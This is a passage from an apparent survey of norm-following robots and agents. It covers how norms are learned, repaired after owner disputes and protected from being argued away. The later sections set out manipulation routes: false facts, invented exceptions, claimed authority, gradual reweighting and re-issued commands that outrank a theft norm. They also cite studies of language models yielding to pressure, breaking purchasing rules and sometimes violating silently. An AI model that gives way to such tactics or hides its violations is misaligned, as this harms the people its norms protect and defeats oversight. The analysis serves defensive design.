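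A designer who writes the arguments by hand may not know all the exceptions that people recognise. The ARIA algorithm can instead build an argument graph from past decisions. Each case lists attributes, such as whether a pedestrian was crossing legally, and the decision. Every attribute value can become a node. ARIA starts with the decision alone and adds one attack at a time, searching for the graph that gets the fewest cases wrong and, among equally accurate graphs, has the fewest attacks. To explain a case, the program removes the nodes that are false in that case and checks whether the graph still accepts the decision.

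Alcaraz tested ARIA on six standard datasets, training on 70% of the cases and testing on the rest. Its graphs gave the recorded answer for an average of 91.5% of the test cases, from 79.3% for heart disease to 95.7% for votes in the US Congress. A standard classifier that offers no arguments averaged 89.5%, but only because it did very badly on heart disease. It was about two points better than ARIA on the other five datasets. Besides heart disease and votes, the datasets cover breast cancer, thyroid disease, irises and wine, so the average is weak evidence of how well ARIA handles norms. ARIA's score of 98.4% on the dilemmas about whom to save is more relevant, though that dataset has only 200 cases.

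An accurate graph, like a fitted formula, may still contain the wrong reasons. But stakeholders can strike out any argument they never held, which is easier than writing all the arguments from scratch.

Correcting the graph changes what Alcaraz's deployed agents do only after retraining, because they no longer consult the stakeholders' models. Until then, an operator can mark an existing norm as in force or suspended, and the agent will adapt if its training included such overrides. It can't take on a new norm this way because it hasn't been trained to follow it, whereas the Tufts planner can plan with a new norm as soon as somebody adds it.

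## Changing a rule, weight or priority after a dispute

Suppose the owner accepts the robot's facts and its norms, and still thinks it should have stayed out of the staff aisle. The robot now has to compute a change to its norms that gives the result the owner wants. Let a be the weight of the aisle norm and m the weight of a missing item. With two listed items in the aisle, going in costs a and staying out costs 2m, so the owner's verdict amounts to an inequality:

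a > 2m

Since m is 3, a has to be above 6. A minimal repair might set it to 6.5, and the robot would then stay out of the aisle for two items. But when the next list has three items in the aisle, the penalty for staying out is 9, so the robot goes in again and it looks to the owner as if the repair had no effect.

### A new weight or a new priority

Raising the weight to 9.5 would only postpone the problem until the fourth item. After the first complaint, the robot should ask about longer lists, because the right repair depends on the answer.

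| What the owner says | What follows if m = 3 | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Stay out for two items" | a > 6 | A higher weight, but how much higher is unknown |
| "Stay out for three, go in for four" | 9 < a < 12 | A weight such as 10.5 |
| "Stay out however many there are" | a > 3n for every number n | A priority above the errand's |
| "Stay out for two items, but go in for one box of medicine" | a > 6 and a < 3 | A separate norm for medicine |

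If no list has more than 20 items, the robot can find the owner's limit with at most five yes-or-no questions by halving the range each time. In the last row, the owner's two wishes are compatible, but no weight fits because the robot's norms treat all items alike, while the owner distinguishes between them.

For an owner who says "however many", a weight of 61 would work on lists of up to 20 items. But the robot would also use that weight in every other conflict. If it also has a norm against blocking a customer's way, with the same priority and a weight of 5, blocking a customer is currently as serious as entering the aisle. With the aisle at 61, the robot would block customers twelve times to avoid entering the aisle once.

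Lowering m to 2.4 would also satisfy a > 2m, but it would change how the robot resolves a different conflict. The robot used to block a customer to get two items, because their combined weight of 6 exceeded the weight of 5 for not blocking. At 2.4 each, the items would total 4.8, so the robot would leave them behind.

A new priority affects other norms even more. If the aisle norm moves up one level, it outranks the customer norm and shares a level with the norm against theft. The theft norm has a weight of only 1, so one visit to the aisle would count as much as five thefts. The aisle norm therefore needs its own level below theft. The errand could instead move down a level. That would leave the aisle and customer norms where they are, but no number of missing items would justify blocking anyone. The owner has to choose between these options, since "however many" settles only the conflict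 between the aisle and the errand.

### Learning weights from many comparisons

One verdict gives one inequality, and a system can collect many. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues did this for self-driving cars in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). They wrote traffic rules in signal temporal logic and gave each part of a formula a positive weight that multiplies the part's robustness. Eight people compared 50 pairs of lawful drives up to a stop sign and 50 past a pedestrian crossing. The method looks for weights that give the preferred drive the higher score in every pair or, if there are none, in as many pairs as it can.

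Weights fitted to 35 of a person's pairs predicted the other 15 with an average accuracy of 77.0% for the stop sign and 91.4% for the crossing. Two standard methods were up to three percentage points less accurate. The methods differed more in safety, because positive weights cannot turn a violation into compliance, so an unlawful drive never scores above a lawful one. In a test based on one participant's answers, the standard methods, trained only on lawful drives, preferred the lawful drive in 40% and 31% of new pairs.

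That guarantee is a drawback when the norm is wrong. If "never put anything down" is part of the formula, putting the watch back will never score above keeping it, whatever preferences the owner expresses, because learning weights can adjust a norm but not remove it.

A builder also can't copy weights learned this way into the Tufts planner, because the planner adds violations up. In weighted signal temporal logic, the score of several norms joined by "and" is the lowest of their weighted scores, so only the worst violation counts. If every violation measured −1 before weighting, entering the aisle would score −5 and leaving any number of items behind would score −3, so the robot would always stay out of the aisle. Adding violations keeps the Tufts planner's inequalities, such as a > 2m, linear, so standard optimisation software can solve them.

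*Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) shows that some preferences can't be matched by adjusting a formula's weights. In one example, a formula requires two quantities to be at least zero, and a person ranks four trajectories that all satisfy it. Adjusting the weights can produce only seven of the 24 possible rankings. Joining the formula to a copy of itself with "or" doesn't change which trajectories satisfy it, but it makes all 24 rankings possible. So when no weights fit a person's verdicts, the person may be consistent and the formula may have the wrong structure, as with the box of medicine.

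### Adding the complaint to the evidence

A learned norm came from evidence, so the robot could treat a complaint as more evidence. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, keep a probability for each of many candidate formulas. Every candidate combines clauses of three kinds: conditions that always hold, subtasks to complete, and the order of the subtasks. For a candidate φ and a set D of trajectories labelled acceptable or unacceptable, Bayes' rule gives

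P(φ | D) ∝ P(φ) · P(D | φ)

P(φ) is the candidate's probability before the evidence, and P(D | φ) measures how well the candidate accounts for the evidence. In the version that worked better in tests, P(D | φ) doubles for each extra clause that an acceptable trajectory satisfies. If ten shoppers put nothing down, this multiplies the odds of a formula with the clause "never put anything down", relative to the same formula without it, by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

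Now the owner tells the robot that it should have put the wrong watch back. Shah and colleagues chose a penalty intended to make one trajectory that breaks a formula cancel out four that satisfy it, so the odds of the rule are still 2⁶ = 64 times what they were at the start. Unless the rule's prior probability was very low, the robot will still not put things back.

Something like this happened in their own data. They recorded people laying a dinner table 71 times, and in all but four cases the person put down the fork before the spoon. Under one of the two sets of prior probabilities they tried, the most probable formula required that order, though the task had no such rule.

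From "That was wrong", the learner can infer only that the trip broke at least one clause of the right formula. A trip the owner calls right is more informative, because it is evidence against every clause it breaks. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) also computes the probability of a specification, but with a model of the environment. Such a model could help a learner distinguish a rule from a side effect of the shop's layout.

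An owner's explicit verdict should count for far more than one more observed shopping trip, since nobody asked the shoppers about putting things down. The survey by Neider and Roy describes solvers that accept both hard constraints, which the answer must satisfy, and soft constraints, which it satisfies where possible. A robot could treat observed trips as soft constraints and an owner's confirmed verdicts as hard ones, but a single mistaken verdict could then remove a good norm.

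### Editing the formula

If the owner rejects the content of a norm, the robot needs a new formula, preferably one close to the old. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples*, built a tool, ATLAS, that finds one. Among the formulas that fit all the labelled trajectories, it chooses the one that keeps the most of the old formula's structure, and breaks ties by choosing the shortest.

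In one example, a robot arm has to reach a green region and avoid a red one. Given trajectories labelled by whether the arm also visits a blue region, ATLAS adds F(blue) to the formula and leaves the rest unchanged. It solved all 20 repair problems of this type, in 37 seconds on average, while an earlier tool that does not use the old formula solved one within the three-minute limit. ATLAS can also loosen a rule by adding a condition. For example, "in X-ray mode, the shield is in place" becomes "in X-ray mode, while the beam is firing, the shield is in place". It solved 53 of 78 problems of this second type.

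A close formula can still be the wrong one. Take the owner who wanted the watch back on its shelf. Several edits to G¬putdown would allow that:

- Delete the norm.
- Allow the robot to put things back where they belong: G¬(putdown ∧ ¬ontoOwnShelf).
- Allow it to put down watches: G¬(putdown ∧ ¬holdingWatch).

The last two are equally long, and both fit the complaint. If the robot chooses the exception for watches, tomorrow it will refuse to put back a pair of glasses. Knowing the owner's reason would let it choose between them, and *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* (2024) describes a way to use such a reason. Its repair algorithm fills the gaps in a template so that the formula fits the demonstrations.

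A small edit can also change behaviour a lot. *Automated Repair of Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems in Simulink Requirements Tables* (2026) measures how close two formulas are by the number of symbols one has to insert, remove or replace. Replacing G with F in the norm about putting things down is a single edit. The result, F¬putdown, requires only that at some moment the robot is not putting something down, which practically every trip satisfies. The method penalises formulas that are true by logic alone, but F¬putdown is not quite one of them, so the penalty would not apply.

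Changing a deadline requires a separate method. *A Geometric Decision Procedure for STL Feasibility and Repair* (Ghosh et al., 2026) relaxes one time limit at a time, for instance by changing "leave within ten minutes" to "leave within twelve". The method certifies any repair it returns, but if it finds none, one may still exist. It can only loosen limits, so it can't help an owner who wants the robot home sooner.

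A repair can also leave the robot with a norm that it can't explain. An owner who says "if only staff can reach it, just leave it" wants an exception to the errand:

⟨o⟩.F(leave ∧ (holding(o) ∨ staffOnly(o)))

The planner can use this formula, but the 2019 sentence generator can't handle its "or". ATLAS accepts restrictions on the form of the answer, which a builder could use to rule out such repairs.

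Engineers usually repair a specification because no controller can satisfy it, rather than because someone has disputed a decision. *Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting* (2021) looks for small edits that make such a specification achievable. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, show that a repair can remove more than it needs to. In their example, a controller shares a data connection between two devices and must not grant access while the connection is locked. Its designers assumed that the connection would never lock, but it did. An earlier repair method removed both the false assumption and the rule about locking. Assuming instead that the connection always becomes available again would have allowed every rule to stay. Georgescu and colleagues found repairs that kept every rule in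 all five of their case studies.

Likewise, if the shopping robot acted on an outdated map, the repair should correct the map and leave the norms alone.

### When the owner has the wrong picture

The owner may also be the one with the outdated map. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats an explanation as a set of corrections to the person's picture of the situation, chosen so that the agent's plan is the best one in the corrected picture. In a 2018 study with the same title, participants understood such explanations and thought them necessary.

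The method usually assumes that the agent is right. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) states this assumption, which is unreasonable for a learned norm. The Tufts group described its dialogue system as a step towards a two-way version, in which each side comes to understand the other's model and values. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* also allows either or both models to change.

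In the staff aisle, two-way reconciliation can take one extra question. Perhaps the owner believes that the tea and soap were by the till, so the robot could have got them without entering the aisle. The robot can reply, "They're only in the staff aisle now. Should I still have stayed out?" If the owner says no, the norms need no repair, and storing a > 6 would have been a mistake. If the owner says yes, a > 6 holds. Looking at the shelf can settle a disagreement about a fact. In a disagreement about a norm, the person should normally prevail if they have the authority to change that norm, because the robot's formula was only an estimate of what people demand.

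The original method gives the person as few corrections as possible, which is sensible for an explanation but can hide other differences. An owner who thinks the aisle norm should have a weight of 5.8 will agree with this trip once they know where the tea is, and the difference between their weight and the agent's will remain undetected.

### Instructions that contradict each other

When an owner changes their mind, the Tufts system either deletes the old norm or ranks the new one above it. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, instead keep every instruction with its date and work out what is allowed from all of them. Their rules for this depend on which instruction is broader and, in some cases, which is later.

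| Instructions | Order | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Keep out of staff areas" and "You may go into the staff aisle" | Permission later | The aisle is allowed and other staff areas are not |
| The same two | Prohibition later | All staff areas are forbidden, including the aisle |
| "You may go into staff areas" and "Keep out of the stockroom" | Either | Staff areas are allowed, except the stockroom |
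| "You may go into staff areas" and "Don't block anyone's way" | Either | Staff areas are allowed unless the robot would block someone |

A permission makes an exception to an earlier prohibition if the prohibition is at least as broad as the permission. In every other conflict, the prohibition takes precedence. The designer chooses a default for anything nobody has mentioned. Olson and colleagues suggest forbidding sensitive acts, such as sharing someone's information, and allowing simple ones, such as walking.

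They proved that the rules never make the same act both permissible and impermissible. They then tested the rules in SocialBot, a program that answers questions about what people like and follows each person's wishes about who may know. It gave the right answer in all 1,536 test dialogues, each with two statements of preference, two instructions and a question. The researchers generated the dialogues themselves to cover every combination, and all of them concern one action, sharing a preference. The perfect score shows that the program follows the rules, but not that the rules match what people mean. For example, someone who has said "keep out of the stockroom" and later says "you may go into all staff areas" may well mean to include the stockroom, but the robot will stay out.

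Olson and colleagues list other limits. The program handles one person's norms at a time, so it can't weigh an owner's wishes against a shop's. It needs enough background knowledge to recognise that a stockroom is a staff area. An instruction such as "you must fetch the tea" gives it permission to fetch the tea but no reason to. The program also has no weights. A robot could use these rules to decide which prohibitions are in force and leave the weighing to its planner.

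### Checks before a change takes effect

Replaying old decisions shows how many of them a repair would change. Suppose the robot has records of 20 trips on which something from the list was in the staff aisle.

| Listed items in the aisle | Trips | Weight 5 (old) | Weight 6.5 | Weight 10.5 | Higher priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | Stay out | Stay out | Stay out | Stay out |
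| 2 | 6 | Go in | Stay out | Stay out | Stay out |
| 3 | 3 | Go in | Go in | Stay out | Stay out |
| 5 | 2 | Go in | Go in | Go in | Stay out |
| Decisions that change | | | 6 | 9 | 11 |

The owner complained about one trip, but even the smallest repair changes six. The robot should list all six, because the owner may have been glad of the shopping on some of those days.

Past trips don't cover every case, so the robot should also look for an imaginary trip on which two possible repairs would have different results. Weights of 6.5 and 10.5 would lead to different decisions on a trip with three items in the aisle. If the robot had asked the owner, "For three items I would still go in. Is that right?", the answer would have exposed the weakness of 6.5 before the robot adopted it. The owner could also preview the repair with the Tufts system's "suppose" move, if a builder extended it to weights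 and priorities.

A logic solver can check whether the repair has made any norms impossible to satisfy. When the user in the Tufts dialogue added "you must not leave the store", the robot should have pointed out that it could not complete its errand without breaking this norm.

Other norms may become idle, meaning they no longer affect what the robot does. For example, a norm about wearing a badge in the staff aisle has no effect if the robot never goes there. An idle norm may be harmless, but in the data connection case it was a sign of a bad repair, because afterwards no rule mentioned the lock. The robot can find idle norms by deleting each one in turn and replaying its trips.

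The robot should also compute the violation cost of the original demonstrations under the new norms. If ordinary shoppers now break a norm repeatedly, either the repair is wrong or the owner wants stricter behaviour than most people practise. This test can only detect problems with new or stricter norms, because loosening or deleting a norm never increases the demonstrations' violation cost. Deleting the norm against theft would therefore pass. To catch such changes, the builder needs some examples of bad behaviour, such as a simulated theft, that must still violate the norms.

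A repair can fit any set of examples too closely. *Automatic Syntax Error Repair for Discrete Controller Synthesis using Large Language Model* (2025) reports that early repair tools for Alloy, a modelling language, overfitted their test suites. Later tools checked general statements about the model in every case up to a size limit. For the robot, such a statement might be that it never leaves a shop with an unpaid item, checked for every shop with up to five items.

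Finally, the owner needs to be able to undo a repair that turns out badly. The robot can make this possible by storing each version of its norms with the date and the complaint that led to it. It can then also cite the change in a justification, as in "I stayed out because of the rule you changed in May."

### Edit the norm or learn it again?

A robot that learns again from all its data, with the complaint added, may correct related mistakes that nobody has noticed, but it may also change norms that nobody complained about. A better fit to the data can also produce worse norms. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) replaced the random search for weights with an exact method and used it to predict the finishing order of Formula 1 races at Monza. With a formula that left out lap times, and data that included cars that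 failed to start or finish, the exact method ordered 90.2% of pairs of cars correctly for the three training years, but only 64.7% for 2025. Random search ordered 81.3% correctly for the training years and averaged 78.9% for 2025. When the formula included lap times, the exact method scored 85.3% for both the training years and 2025.

In another of their tests, a robot learned its route from five comparisons, and reversing one of them changed the route. They count this as a strength, since the method responds to what people want. But it also means that, with so little data, a single careless answer given after a dispute can change what the robot does.

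A direct edit is quicker and easier to predict, and the owner knows what has changed. But it may fit only the case that prompted it. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, users add restrictions until they accept a plan, and the paper similarly warns that the same restrictions may not produce a good plan for another goal or starting point. Relearning can also undo an edit. If the robot later relearns from the original shoppers, who never put anything down, the spurious norm will return.

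Most disputes are better handled by editing the norm the owner has identified and storing the verdict as a hard constraint on any future learning. Relearning makes sense when no choice of weights and priorities fits all the stored verdicts any longer, or when complaints about the same norm continue. The relearned norms should then go through the same checks as an edit, and the replayed trips should include every one that was disputed in the past.

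## Keeping legitimate rules from being argued away

An agent that lets people correct its norms also lets them talk it out of good ones. Someone who has spotted a mistaken norm may say exactly the same thing as someone who merely finds a norm inconvenient. In the 2019 dialogue system, anyone who could speak to the shopping robot could delete its norm against theft, without giving any argument, by telling it "you may leave the store while holding anything which you have not bought".

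Someone could also get around the norm against theft without removing it, by giving the errand again as a new command. The robot would rank the command above that norm, as it did with every new norm, and steal whatever it couldn't afford. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* suggests letting only trusted users remove norms, and perhaps making some moral norms irremovable. Neither measure would stop this second attack, because a new norm could still outrank the one against theft.

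### Ways around a norm

A person can get around a norm by changing any of the things that a decision depends on:

- With a false claim of fact, they change what the robot believes. If it accepts "I've already paid for the watch online", it will carry the watch out without breaking its norm against theft.
- With an invented exception, they change when a norm applies: "Robots can use the staff aisle when the shop is busy."
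- With a claim of authority, they change whose word counts: "I'm the manager, and I'm telling you to go in."
- With many small reweightings, they change how much a norm counts, a little at a time.

False facts are awkward to detect because they leave every norm as it was, so a check on the norms finds nothing wrong.

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, describe a robot that accepts an exception on a person's word. The robot stands at the edge of a surface and refuses to walk forward because there is no support ahead. The person says "I will catch you", and at the next command the robot walks. Its safety rule allows exceptions, but nothing in the published rules checks whether a claimed exception is true, and the robot's only source for the claim was the person who wanted it to walk.

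A false claim can give someone authority over an agent's work. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a language model that ran a small shop in the company's offices. During a vote on a name for the shop's new AI chief executive, an employee told the model that their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg". The model believed this without evidence and, after a further suggestion, announced that a member of staff had become the shop's actual chief executive.

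### Emptying the staff-aisle norm

Small reweightings are the hardest to resist, because each may be reasonable. Suppose the aisle norm has a weight of 10.5 and each missing item a weight of 3, so the robot stays out of the aisle for three items and goes in for four. Over the next few months the owner complains three times, and each time the robot lowers the aisle norm's weight just enough to satisfy the complaint. The last two columns show how many decisions would change if the robot replayed the 20 recorded trips from the earlier example.

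| Complaint | New aisle weight | The robot now goes in for | Changes from the previous version | Changes from the first version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "You left three things behind, and the aisle was empty" | 8.5 | Three items or more | 3 | 3 |
| "I couldn't cook without those two" | 5.5 | Two items or more | 6 | 9 |
| "That was my medicine" | 2.5 | Any item | 9 | 18 |

The robot still states the aisle norm when asked for its rules, and the norm still stops it from using the aisle as a short cut. But the norm no longer stops it from fetching anything on the list. Nobody asked for that change, and the owner may have acted in good faith. The third repair was the wrong kind, because a separate norm for medicine would have resolved the complaint.

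Locking the aisle's weight at 10.5 wouldn't prevent this, because raising a missing item's weight from 3 to 11 has the same effect. Exceptions for busy days, blocked routes and urgent items may also each be sensible, yet together cover nearly every occasion when the robot has a reason to enter the aisle. The robot should therefore compare each proposed change with both the version just before it and the last version that a responsible person reviewed.

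### How readily language models give way

Most of the evidence on pressure concerns language models, whose tendency to agree with their users researchers call sycophancy. Counting how often a model gives way is a poor measure, because a model that never gives way can't be corrected either. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, therefore challenged seven models both when a simulated user was right and when the user was wrong. If H is the share of right challenges that a model accepts and F the share of wrong ones, its ability to tell them apart is

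d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A model that accepts 90% of right challenges and 50% of wrong ones has a d′ of 1.28. So does a model that accepts 50% and 10%, which is more stubborn but no more discerning.

The two GPT-6 models tested gave way to a wrong user in at most 25% of conversations and had a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8. Llama 3.3 70B gave way in 96% to 100% of conversations, whether the user was right or wrong. Citing a textbook that the model couldn't consult made five of the seven models more likely to give way and four worse at telling right users from wrong ones. More forceful wording had little further effect, and the models were most likely to give way at the first challenge.

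The same kinds of pressure had much less effect on actions governed by a clear rule. In a second test, the models worked as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed the customer's identity. Five of the seven, including Llama, never broke this rule across 960 conversations each that lacked valid confirmation, and they carried out at least 98% of legitimate requests. The smallest model, Ministral 3B, broke the rule in 36% of conversations where the customer claimed authority, but in at most 5% under any other kind of pressure.

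Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, found written rules much easier to override. Twelve models acted as purchasing assistants under an environmental regulation, and the certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. A manager's blanket permission to use any supplier reduced compliance to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and fine. In a version with neutral wording and weak enforcement, no model complied more than 9% of the time when an employee cited a deadline. Grok 4.1 Fast complied only 8% of the time in that version even without a deadline, but GPT-OSS-120B fell from at least 84% to 9%. Adding an instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked brought only one model back to full compliance under deadline pressure.

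The two studies' results probably differ because the rules were set up differently. In the support test, a system message settled whether the agent could act, and the customer could not change it. The purchasing assistants were told to save money and had to judge how much force a regulation had. In one condition, mentioning a small, unlikely fine cut Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100% to 34%, as if the fine were the price of breaking the rule. A norm's weight is designed to let an agent trade a violation against other goals, whereas a priority is not.

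Language models may also be easier to persuade in small steps than in large ones. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, had eight models place their views of moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then gave them arguments for other positions. The models' average answers moved 30% to 50% of the way towards positions one or two points away, but 7% to 24% of the way towards those four or more points away. A persuader might therefore shift a model further with a series of arguments for small changes, though Wang and Koch didn't test this. They also warn that a model that discounts distant views may reject a legitimate correction.

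Challenging a model's answer without giving a reason can help as well as harm. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged small open models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When Qwen3-4B had at most 96 tokens (word fragments) for its reply, the challenge left its accuracy unchanged or slightly lower. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. In *Not One Belief* (2026), by contrast, challenges without a reason turned correct answers into wrong ones and did not correct wrong answers.

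Whether challenging a set of norms improves it depends on how many of them are right to begin with. If nine in ten of a robot's norms are right and people challenge them at random, the challenges will remove more wrong norms than right ones only if the robot is more than nine times as likely to give up a wrong norm as a right one.

### What carries over to explicit norms

An agent with explicit norms is immune to some of this pressure, because its planner computes the same penalties however often the owner repeats a complaint. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that models' stated beliefs shift as a conversation grows, but a stored formula stays the same until something edits it.

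An agent that keeps dated versions of its norms can also check a claim such as "you agreed last week that this was fine". When Wang and Koch falsely told their models that a position was their own previous answer, GPT-4o favoured that position over its real view in about 90% of cases, and the five newer models did so in 12% to 42%.

This protection no longer applies once the system turns a person's words into a norm, a weight or a fact. The 2019 system accepts every change it can parse, so its H and F are both 100% for well-formed requests, which is no better than Llama. A builder might add a language model to judge which objections are reasonable, but then the robot inherits that model's sycophancy.

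A model that judges disputes may also be sensitive to how people tell their stories. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 everyday conflicts from an internet forum. Retelling a conflict from another point of view changed 24.3% of the verdicts, while trivial edits changed 7.5%. Trying to persuade the model did not always help the narrator, and self-justification often backfired. The model should therefore use the robot's record of the trip, in a fixed format, as well as the owner's account.

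### When the robot's reply weakens a norm

A robot can also influence people. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, showed 58 people videos of a humanoid robot in a laboratory. In one version, a person told the robot to knock over a computer, and it asked which of two it should knock over. In the other, the person told it to inspect a computer, and it asked which one to inspect. Participants rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer before and after watching the video.

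The ratings rose about one standard deviation more among those who saw the first version (95% credible interval 0.49 to 1.60). The Bayes factor was about 310, meaning the data were about 310 times more probable if the versions had different effects than if they didn't. Participants also came to believe that the robot saw less wrong in it. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the person's order, rather than the robot's question, may have caused the change. They measured opinions immediately afterwards, not behaviour. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) examines whether the influence of language models with a built-in moral outlook on people lasts for weeks.

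A robot that settles disputes by asking questions could have the same effect. "How many items would have made it right to go in?" implies that some number would. That may be harmless for the staff aisle, but the same question about theft would suggest that enough shopping could justify stealing. The robot should ask about a norm's weight only if that weight is open to change. Otherwise it could weaken the norm among the people it later relearns its norms from, and their behaviour would seem to confirm the weaker version.

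### How to refuse

Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"* argues that devious masters and misunderstood commands are a greater threat than disobedient machines. Briggs and Scheutz list five questions for a robot to settle before it accepts a command:

1. Does it know how to do this?
2. Is it physically able to?
3. Can it do it now, given its other goals?
4. Does its social role oblige it to obey this person?
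5. Would obeying violate a norm?

When the robot refuses a request, it should say which condition failed so that the person knows what to do next. Someone who lacks the authority to change a norm can ask a person who has it, whereas repeating the request would waste time.

In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (2021), Briggs, Williams and colleagues review experiments in which people told a robot to knock down towers of cans, one of which it had apparently just built. A human operator controlled the robot, which protested when participants chose that tower and showed distress if they insisted. The robot obeyed after three repeated requests, but roughly a third to a half of the participants ended the task before then. Obeying after repeated requests would be a bad design for protecting a norm, because it teaches people that persistence works.

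People also judge how harshly a robot refuses. In another experiment, 58 people watched a person ask a robot either to give a hint in a board game or to look for money in an absent player's wallet. The robot replied with a mild question, such as whether the person was sure they should be asking, or with a rebuke. Participants found the rebuke much too harsh for the hint request, and there was weaker evidence that they found the question too mild for the wallet request. Neither reply changed their view of what was permissible. Briggs and colleagues suspect this is because neither implied that the robot might comply, unlike the question about which computer to knock over.

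Language models tend to disagree too mildly. According to *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), they obscure their disagreement with affirmative phrasing, and their phrasing is related to how well they correct people's beliefs. The shopping robot could refuse politely but clearly by saying, "I won't leave with things I haven't paid for, and I can't change that rule for you. I can pass on your objection."

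### Safeguards and what they cost

Briggs and Scheutz's robot accepts ordinary goals from supervisors but certain reserved goals only from administrators. A builder could likewise reserve changes to norms for administrators. But someone with authority over a robot doesn't necessarily have authority over every norm it follows. The staff-aisle norm protects the shop, so the robot's owner can reasonably make it stricter, but the shop should decide whether to loosen it. The owner's control over the weights of missing items therefore needs a limit too, because raising those weights loosens the aisle norm. Roles also require a way to prove identity, and they shut out people who may be right, such as a customer whose way the robot keeps blocking.

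Protecting a norm means protecting everything that gives it force. For the norm against theft, that includes:

- The formula, with any exceptions.
- Its weight and its priority, including its rank relative to norms that people add later.
- The meaning of its predicates, so that nobody can redefine "bought" to include items the robot has merely scanned.

Protecting norms makes the robot rigid. A protected norm at the top of a strict ranking can keep the robot from acting at all, like the self-driving car that never leaves the garage, and two protected norms may conflict in a case their designer didn't foresee.

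Requiring evidence for facts and exceptions works best when the evidence comes from somewhere the claimant can't write to, such as the system message in the support test. The robot could treat an item as bought only when the shop's payment system confirms it. When that system is down, an owner who has paid will have to leave without the watch.

Asking a language model to demand evidence has a similar drawback. Basta and colleagues told three models to change an answer only for reasons that held up when re-checked. When challengers claimed authority, Llama's acceptance of wrong challenges fell from 97% to 11%, but its acceptance of right ones also fell, from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna became more reluctant to accept either kind and no better at telling them apart.

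Limits on scope and time reduce the harm from mistakes. The robot could interpret "you may go into the staff aisle" as permission for this trip and this shop only, unless someone with authority extends it. This suits urgent requests, which the robot often can't verify in time. But the owner has to repeat corrections that should have been permanent, and may start approving extensions without thinking. The robot should also count renewals, because a permission renewed every week is effectively a permanent change that nobody has reviewed as one.

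A limit on total change deals with the reweightings. If someone had to review the norm before more than five of the 20 replayed decisions could change, the first complaint in the table would go through and the second would trigger a review. The right limit is a matter of judgement, and a low one would also delay good repairs.

The people a norm protects are the natural reviewers. The shop's staff may know that the aisle has wet floors or that robots have been getting in their way, which the owner has no reason to consider. But consulting them takes time and may reveal the owner's shopping habits. A second AI system could review instead, but it may share the first one's weaknesses. In Anthropic's shop, an AI chief executive built on the same model as the shopkeeper approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Fixed procedures, such as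 checking prices and delivery times before making an offer, helped more.

Logs allow somebody to discover manipulation after the fact and reverse it. In the procedure given in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), a reader identifies the explicit policy and then checks whether the agent violated it because the user had pressed for an exception. In Okamoto and colleagues' tests, 96% of 6,743 violations came with reasoning that mentioned the regulation, so a reader could usually find them. The rest were silent, and two of the most compliant models had the highest rates of silent violations. A robot with explicit norms can keep a more useful log if it stores each version of its norms with a record of who asked for the change and what evidence they gave. But such a log also records people's lives in detail, and it can't help prevent manipulation unless somebody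 reads it.

### Protected norms can be wrong

Protecting whichever learned norms have the most evidence behind them could make a mistake permanent. "Never put anything down" would be protected, because every shopper the robot watched had obeyed that norm, and the robot would then refuse the complaints that could have exposed the mistake. Even a good norm may need to change, for instance if the shop opens the staff aisle to customers.

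People should therefore be able to appeal a protected norm, but not change it on the spot. The robot keeps following the norm, records the objection and passes it to someone other than the objector who has the authority to change the norm. That reviewer can wait for evidence, hear from the shop and look for similar complaints. Complaints from ten people who each wanted to put something back are much better evidence of a mistaken norm than ten complaints from one person.

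Owners can be allowed to appeal every norm, even the one against theft, without giving manipulators a reason to pressure the robot. The robot can't grant the appeal, so pressing it gains nothing, and the reviewer doesn't have to decide while someone is waiting at the shop door. Ruling out appeals for some norms could also encourage manipulation, because an owner who can't challenge a norm honestly has more reason to get around it by falsely telling the robot that they have already paid.

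## Whether justifications help people find mistaken norms

An appeal begins when somebody notices that a norm is wrong. A faithful and readable justification should make the mistake easier to notice, but only an experiment can show whether it does. Researchers have tested parts of this process by asking people to check temporal-logic specifications, look for faults in an agent's behaviour and correct what a robot has learned. Some results look discouraging and others look good, but both depend heavily on how the researchers scored the answers.

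### Checking specifications by hand

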